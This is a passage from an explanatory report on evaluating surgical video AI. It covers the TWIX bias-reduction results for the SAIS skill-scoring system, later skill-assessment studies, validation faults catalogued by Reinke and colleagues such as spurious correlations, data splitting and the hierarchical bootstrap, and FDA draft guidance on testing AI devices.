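(The published formula has ŷ_t and 1 − ŷ_t the other way round. That would reward wrong answers, so it is presumably a misprint.)

Kiyasseh and colleagues judged the effect by the negative predictive value (NPV) of the worst-served group in each grouping. They did not use the gap between groups because it can shrink when the better-served group gets worse. For needle handling at USC, the NPV of the worst-served caseload group rose by only 2%. For needle driving at USC, the worst-served group's NPV rose by 19% in the prostate volume grouping and 20% in the cancer severity grouping. The paper gives both 20% and 32% for needle driving in the caseload grouping, but 20% is more believable because a 32% rise from 0.75 would mean an NPV of 0.99.

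Gains from TWIX were smaller elsewhere. At St. Antonius, performance in needle driving rose 1% for the worst-served prostate volume group. In Houston, TWIX helped only occasionally, and where performance fell for the worst-served group, it had fallen overall too. Kiyasseh and colleagues suggest that surgeons stitch differently from one hospital to the next. Among the medical students, SAIS underrated men's skill more often than women's, and TWIX reduced this bias.

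The companion paper gives the effect on overall performance as AUROC:

| Task and hospital | Without TWIX | With TWIX |
|---|---|---|
| Handling, USC | 0.849 | 0.859 |
| Handling, St. Antonius | 0.873 | 0.885 |
| Handling, Houston | 0.795 | 0.794 |
| Driving, USC | 0.822 | 0.850 |
| Driving, St. Antonius | 0.800 | 0.837 |
| Driving, Houston | 0.728 | 0.757 |

These gains are no larger than the usual standard deviation across the ten splits (about 0.02 to 0.06), but five of the six go in the same direction.

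Some results in the companion paper count against the idea that TWIX works by directing attention to the right frames. The paper measures how well SAIS's choice of important frames matches the human marks, on a scale where random choice would give about 0.3. For needle handling at USC, the match improved from 0.488 to 0.677, but the AUROC rose by only 0.01. For needle driving, the match hardly improved from 0.428, yet the AUROC rose by about 0.03 at every hospital. Perhaps any additional training task would have helped by reducing overfitting on a few hundred clips. Training with randomly placed marks of the same length would test this. TWIX also teaches SAIS only when to look, so SAIS could still rely on a misleading cue inside the marked frames, such as the look of the tissue.

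Kiyasseh and colleagues compared TWIX with two other remedies for needle handling at USC. One enlarged the training set from 742 clips to 1,522 by adding medium-skill clips to the low-skill class. The other pretrained SAIS on about eight million images of the same surgical step from all three hospitals. Averaged over the groupings, the worst-served group's NPV rose by 3.7% with the extra clips, 7.7% with pretraining and 3.0% with TWIX. Its PPV fell by 6.7% with the extra clips and 7.0% with pretraining, but rose by 4.0% with TWIX. Lowering the threshold for a high rating would have much the same effect as the extra clips or pretraining, because SAIS would then rate fewer clips as low, with more certainty, and more poor clips as high. A new threshold would not normally improve both measures, as TWIX did.

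### Skill scoring since 2023

An outside group would find it hard to repeat this comparison because the videos of real operations are not public. Later work has mostly tested whether scores remain accurate for new surgeons, rather than whether errors are spread equally across surgeons.

*Video-based Surgical Skill Assessment* (Rezaei, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) reports 96.9% accuracy on the JIGSAWS videos when every test surgeon was absent from training. This is the right test for JIGSAWS because its labels of novice, intermediate and expert describe the surgeon, so a model could otherwise predict the label by recognising the person. But only two of the eight surgeons are experts, so when one of them is the test case, the model has only one expert to learn from.

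Cheng, Abdul-Muhsin and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cross-Rubric Surgical Skill Assessment via Joint Embedding Prediction*, used 314 suturing videos from 157 medical students and kept each student's videos in the same data split. Their model assigned 84.8% of the test videos to the correct one of three skill levels, compared with 76.8% for a version that predicted scores directly. The difference is fewer than four of the 46 test videos. They also applied a related model to JIGSAWS without retraining, and its scores correlated positively with a surgeon's ratings. Heat maps showed that it focused on the instruments and thread more than a comparison model did. This is reassuring, but a model can focus on the instruments and still base its scores on the wrong feature.

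Deo, Pasupulety and colleagues, in *Automated Suturing Skill Assessment in Robot-assisted Surgery from Endoscopic Videos*, split the EASE scheme into seven finer skills and trained a system on 80 prostate operations. The complete system had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.83 for six skills but only 0.60 for wrist rotation while withdrawing the needle. They list agreement between raters as a weakness of EASE.

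Skill ratings are less reliable in other kinds of surgery. *RAUL* (2026), on operations that pass a thin camera up towards the kidney, cites a study in which video reviewers could not reliably tell skilled surgeons from less skilled ones. A model trained on such ratings would learn the raters' noise, so equal accuracy across groups would be weak evidence of fairness.

Tests at other hospitals are still uncommon. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a systematic review, found 37 studies on skill assessment and training, but only three had external or multicentre validation. *Objective technical skills assessment in laparoscopic cholecystectomy* found no study of gallbladder removal that linked a tool's scores to how surgeons learned or how patients fared. Without that link, nobody can be certain whether SAIS or the raters are wrong when they disagree about a clip.

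## How standard validation hides these failures

A held-out test would have missed most of the failures in the earlier sections. The pneumonia networks scored well on pooled X-rays from their own hospitals. Following the surgeon's instruments raises a gallbladder network's score when the surgeon is experienced.

Reinke, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development*, catalogued faults in how researchers test surgical video models. They used a Delphi process, in which experts answer questionnaires separately, see the group's answers and answer again until they largely agree. The panel had 92 members, about 70% of them in Europe, and between 46% and 70% took part in each of the six rounds. The panel agreed on 18 faults and 124 recommendations. A consensus shows only what experts believe goes wrong, so the team also screened published papers and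 measured the effect of some faults.

### Faults in the test data

Test data are unrepresentative if they leave out conditions in which the model will be used. Reinke and colleagues found that most of the data in 65 tasks from competitions on surgical and endoscopic data between 2018 and 2023 came from a few western European countries, particularly France, the United Kingdom and Germany. Developers can also make data unrepresentative by discarding dark, smoky or blurred frames. In one comparison, networks trained without such frames did considerably worse on difficult frames, and the ranking of the networks changed. A test set cleaned in the same way would have hidden both effects.

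Spurious correlations do the most harm when the test data share them. Reinke and colleagues give the example of a bleeding detector developed on videos in which a suction device appears only during bleeding. If 200 of 1,000 test frames show bleeding and suction appears in exactly those 200, a network that detects only the suction device gets every frame right. In an operation, surgeons also use suction to clear rinsing fluid, which would set off false alarms. The network would also miss bleeding until someone noticed it and used the suction device, much as a network that relies on chest drains to detect collapsed lungs misses untreated cases.

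Poor data splitting makes the training and test sets too alike. A video contains thousands of nearly identical frames, so if developers split frames at random, most test frames have close neighbours in the training set. The patient, surgeon, camera and lighting are then the same in both sets, so the test does not measure how the model performs when any of them changes. Reinke and colleagues showed this with a U-Net that outlined instruments in bowel surgery. When the training, validation and test sets all included frames from every patient, the Dice score was 0.74 on the test frames, compared with 0.55 on unseen patients. Their description does not make clear whether the 0.55 comes from the same network or from one trained on a patient-by-patient split, but the 19-point gap is large either way.

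Splitting by patient solves only part of the problem, because one surgeon or hospital can still supply patients to both the training and test sets. The evaluation of SAIS, the skill-scoring system, had this weakness at USC, where most test surgeons had probably supplied training clips too. Reinke and colleagues recommend choosing the split to match the claim. A developer who says that a model works for new surgeons or new hospitals should test it on surgeons or hospitals that supplied no training data.

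### How common the faults are

Reinke and colleagues screened the surgical papers from the 2023 and 2025 editions of MICCAI, the leading conference on medical image computing. The table gives the main results.

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers screened | 46 | 89 |
| Median number of training videos | 37 | 35 |
| Median number of test videos | 22 | 10 |
| Test set clearly untouched during development | 47% | 22% |
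| Unclear whether the test set was untouched | 37% | 74% |
| Dependence between frames of one video or patient handled properly | 5% | 1% |
| Papers with confidence intervals | 1 | 1 |

The share of papers that described their test set unclearly doubled, but the real increase may be smaller. Two people read each 2023 paper and a senior researcher settled disagreements, whereas one person read all the 2025 papers and may have chosen "unclear" more readily. The share of papers that had clearly used their test set during development, or fell into some other category, shrank from about 16% to 4%. Readers can't tell from an unclear description whether anyone misused the test set.

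Of the 46 papers in the 2023 screening, 41 did not consider spurious correlations, three mentioned them without acting on them, and one took them into account in its model. Only nine papers clearly tested a model on a different kind of data, such as data from another centre or type of surgery.

### Why thousands of frames can amount to ten tests

Suppose a test set has 200 frames from each of ten patients. The network labels every frame correctly for nine patients and every frame wrongly for the tenth, whose tissue is badly inflamed. Its accuracy is 90%. Treating the 2,000 frames as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 88.7% to 91.3%, which is misleadingly narrow because all the errors come from one patient.

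But the test contains ten results, nine successes and one failure, and an exact interval for the success rate runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. If one patient in ten has such inflammation, another sample of ten patients would include none of them about 35% of the time, and the network would score 100%. About 26% of the time the sample would include two or more, and the network would score 80% or less. Taking 2,000 frames from each patient instead of 200 would make the interval calculated from frames much narrower without adding any information about inflamed tissue.

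Real frames from one video resemble each other less than this. If the videos are about equally long, a standard formula gives the factor by which the interval for an average score should widen:

widening ≈ √(1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

Here m is the number of frames per video and ρ is the correlation between the scores of two frames from the same video. If ρ is 0, those scores are no more alike than scores from different videos, and if ρ is 1, they are always the same. In the example, m is 200 and ρ is 1, so the interval should be about 14 times wider.

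Reinke and colleagues measured the widening with the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the test data. The simple version randomly draws as many frames as the original test set contains, with replacement, and computes the score. After 1,000 repetitions, the range of the middle 95% of scores is the confidence interval. The hierarchical version first draws whole videos with replacement and then frames within each, so the interval also reflects differences between patients.

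They first applied both versions to ten networks that had outlined instruments in 2,231 frames from ten bowel operations, part of a 2019 competition. The hierarchical version gave intervals for the Dice score that were 2.3 times wider (the median across the networks). By the formula, with about 223 frames per video, a correlation of only about 0.02 between frames of the same video is enough to widen the intervals this much.

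The second test used one network that recognised surgical actions in gallbladder operations. For each frame, it named combinations of instrument, action and target from 100 possibilities, such as a grasper pulling back the gallbladder. The interval for its average precision, averaged over the 100 combinations, became 13.3 times wider. The interval for top-5 accuracy, which measures how often a correct combination is among the network's five most likely, became 7.2 times wider.

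The 13.3-fold widening is harder to interpret than the 2.3-fold one. The paper reports 3,946 frames from 45 videos, or about 88 per video. For a plain average, the formula allows a widening of at most √88, or 9.4. Part of the excess is probably because average precision is not a plain average over frames. Many of the 100 combinations are rare, so leaving out one video can remove every example of some of them. The two methods also seem to have computed slightly different quantities, because the researchers averaged the scores per video only in the hierarchical version.

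Wider intervals can remove a network's apparent lead. In the instrument competition, the network with the highest average Dice score had no clear lead over several competitors once the researchers resampled whole videos. Resampling captures only the variation in the test set. All ten bowel operations came from Heidelberg, so even the wider intervals leave out differences between hospitals.

### Results by condition

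A single average can hide poor results under particular conditions. Reinke and colleagues used existing notes on what was visible in each frame to break down the results of seven networks from the same competition, which all had to mark each instrument separately. In the 260 frames where instruments crossed, the median Dice score was 0.34 lower than over all 2,231 frames, and one network's score was 0.52 lower. Smoke and motion caused smaller but clear drops.

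Telling crossed instruments apart is part of the task, so they are not really an extraneous variable. Mistakes there also lower the score sharply. If a network marks every pixel of two crossed instruments of 100 pixels each but merges them into one region, that region has a Dice score of 0.67 for one instrument. The other instrument counts as missed and scores 0, so the average is 0.33.

The analysis probably understates the effect of common conditions, because the researchers compared each group of frames with the whole test set, which includes that group. Blood appeared in 1,765 frames, or 79% of the total. If blood lowered the average score by 0.20 compared with frames without blood, the bloody frames would be only 0.04 below the overall average. Reflections appeared in 98% of frames, so this comparison could hardly detect their effect at all. Comparing frames with blood to frames without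 it would avoid the problem. (The researchers used medians, for which the arithmetic is less exact, but the same problem arises.)

The groups also overlap, since a smoky frame can contain blood and a moving instrument. Results by condition therefore show where a network fails but not which condition causes the failure. The smoke experiment could separate the conditions because the experimenters repeated the robot's motions and changed one condition at a time.

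An average over all frames also gives long operations more weight than short ones, and routine steps more weight than brief, dangerous ones. Reinke and colleagues ranked ten networks by their fifth-percentile score, which reflects performance on their worst frames. When they repeated the ranking with five other ways of combining frames, videos and surgical steps, a different network came first in 80% of these rankings. Of the 2023 papers, 28% reported results by condition, and none clearly accounted for clinical importance when averaging.

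Some changes in score come from the recording settings. Reinke and colleagues tested one network on the same gallbladder videos at three resolutions and three frame rates, and its accuracy, recall and F1 score varied noticeably. They attribute this to the measures being sensitive to these settings. That is plausible for frame rate, which changes how many frames each part of the operation contributes to the score. But a lower resolution also changes the network's input, so some of the variation could be a real change in performance caused by distribution shift.

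### Checks for spurious correlations

Reinke and colleagues recommend several checks for confounders, here meaning extraneous variables that correlate with the label. No single check is enough.

Developers can prevent some shortcuts during data collection by making sure that each confounder varies within every class. For the bleeding detector, that means including frames with bleeding but no suction, and frames with suction but no bleeding. But suction remains a useful shortcut unless it is equally common in both classes. If it appears in 90% of bleeding frames and 10% of the others, and the classes are equally common, a network that detects only suction is right 90% of the time. Developers often cannot achieve this balance, because they cannot ask surgeons to leave bleeding untreated or to work outside the safe zone. The camera and the surgeon also usually stay the same throughout a video,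 so ten test videos usually cover at most ten combinations of the two.

An audit compares the recording details with the labels before training. It takes little work and would have found the colour charts in the skin images, but it can find only links between labels and details that somebody recorded. A standard audit of gallbladder videos would miss the shortcut based on the position of the surgeon's instrument relative to the safe zone, because that position is not in a video's metadata. An audit also cannot show whether a network uses a link.

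Developers can also alter a cue, as in the consistency test with moving instruments and the test with inserted colour charts. This gives the most direct evidence that a network relies on a shortcut, and it often needs no new expert labels. But developers have to suspect the cue first, and an unrealistic edit, such as the bright spots added to gallbladder images, can change the network's output just because the edited image differs from the training images. Real changes, such as a surgeon moving an instrument, are more convincing but harder to obtain.

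Reporting results by condition can reveal both shifts and shortcuts, provided that the test set contains cases where they cause errors. If suction always accompanied bleeding, a bleeding detector that relied on suction would still be right on frames with and without suction, so separate scores for the two groups would look normal. The useful frames are those with bleeding but no suction, and a test set collected in the same way as the training set may contain none. When it contains a few, they often come from one or two patients, so the score is very uncertain. The hierarchical bootstrap would show a wide interval if those patients differed, but with a single patient it could not measure differences between patients.

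### What the US regulator asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medical devices can be sold in the United States, has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI. Reinke and colleagues count only six that its panel for general and plastic surgery had approved by 2025, and 17 in gastroenterology and urology. The FDA's most detailed advice on testing AI devices is a draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). The guidance is not binding, so manufacturers can use another approach if it meets the law.

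In the draft, the FDA warns about several of the problems described here. It gives the example of skin images in which every diseased case was photographed with the same instrument or with a ruler, and says that a model can learn such a confounder and appear accurate. It adds that spurious correlations are particularly hard to identify when the validation data contain the same confounders as the development data. For the test data, it recommends that manufacturers:

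- keep the data away from the people developing the model, and generally collect them at sites that supplied no development data
- use several sites, for example at least three in different parts of the United States
- describe the recording equipment and conditions, including whether a patient was walking, resting or standing if that affects the signal
- process the data only in ways that match real use, which would rule out discarding difficult frames unless the device also does so
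- report results for subgroups defined by patient characteristics, equipment and other important variables
- test how the model copes with reasonably foreseeable changes in its input and conditions of use, where the risk justifies it

Testing at new sites would have exposed the pneumonia networks' failures, but three sites can easily miss a problem that depends on the hospital. If a fifth of hospitals use a camera that a network cannot handle, there is about a 51% chance that none of three randomly chosen hospitals uses it. New sites would probably not expose the instrument shortcut in gallbladder surgery. The last recommendation could help there if manufacturers counted a trainee's misplaced instrument as a foreseeable change.

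The FDA also distinguishes testing a device alone from testing people with and without it. A network that follows the surgeon's instrument could score well when tested alone and still add nothing to the surgeon's judgement. Comparing surgeons with and without the network could reveal this. Bile duct injuries are so rare that detecting a reduction would take many thousands of operations, so a practical study would have to measure something else, such as how often surgeons identify the ducts correctly.

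The draft dates from January 2025, and the FDA put its completion on a second-tier list for fiscal 2026. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that it is now among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027, along with a guidance on surgical robots that the agency published in draft in late September 2026.

Devices that use generative AI may follow different rules. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate them, and according to the law firm Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), it is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for more monitoring afterwards. Hospitals would then have to detect more of these failures themselves, usually without expert labels to check the model's answers against.
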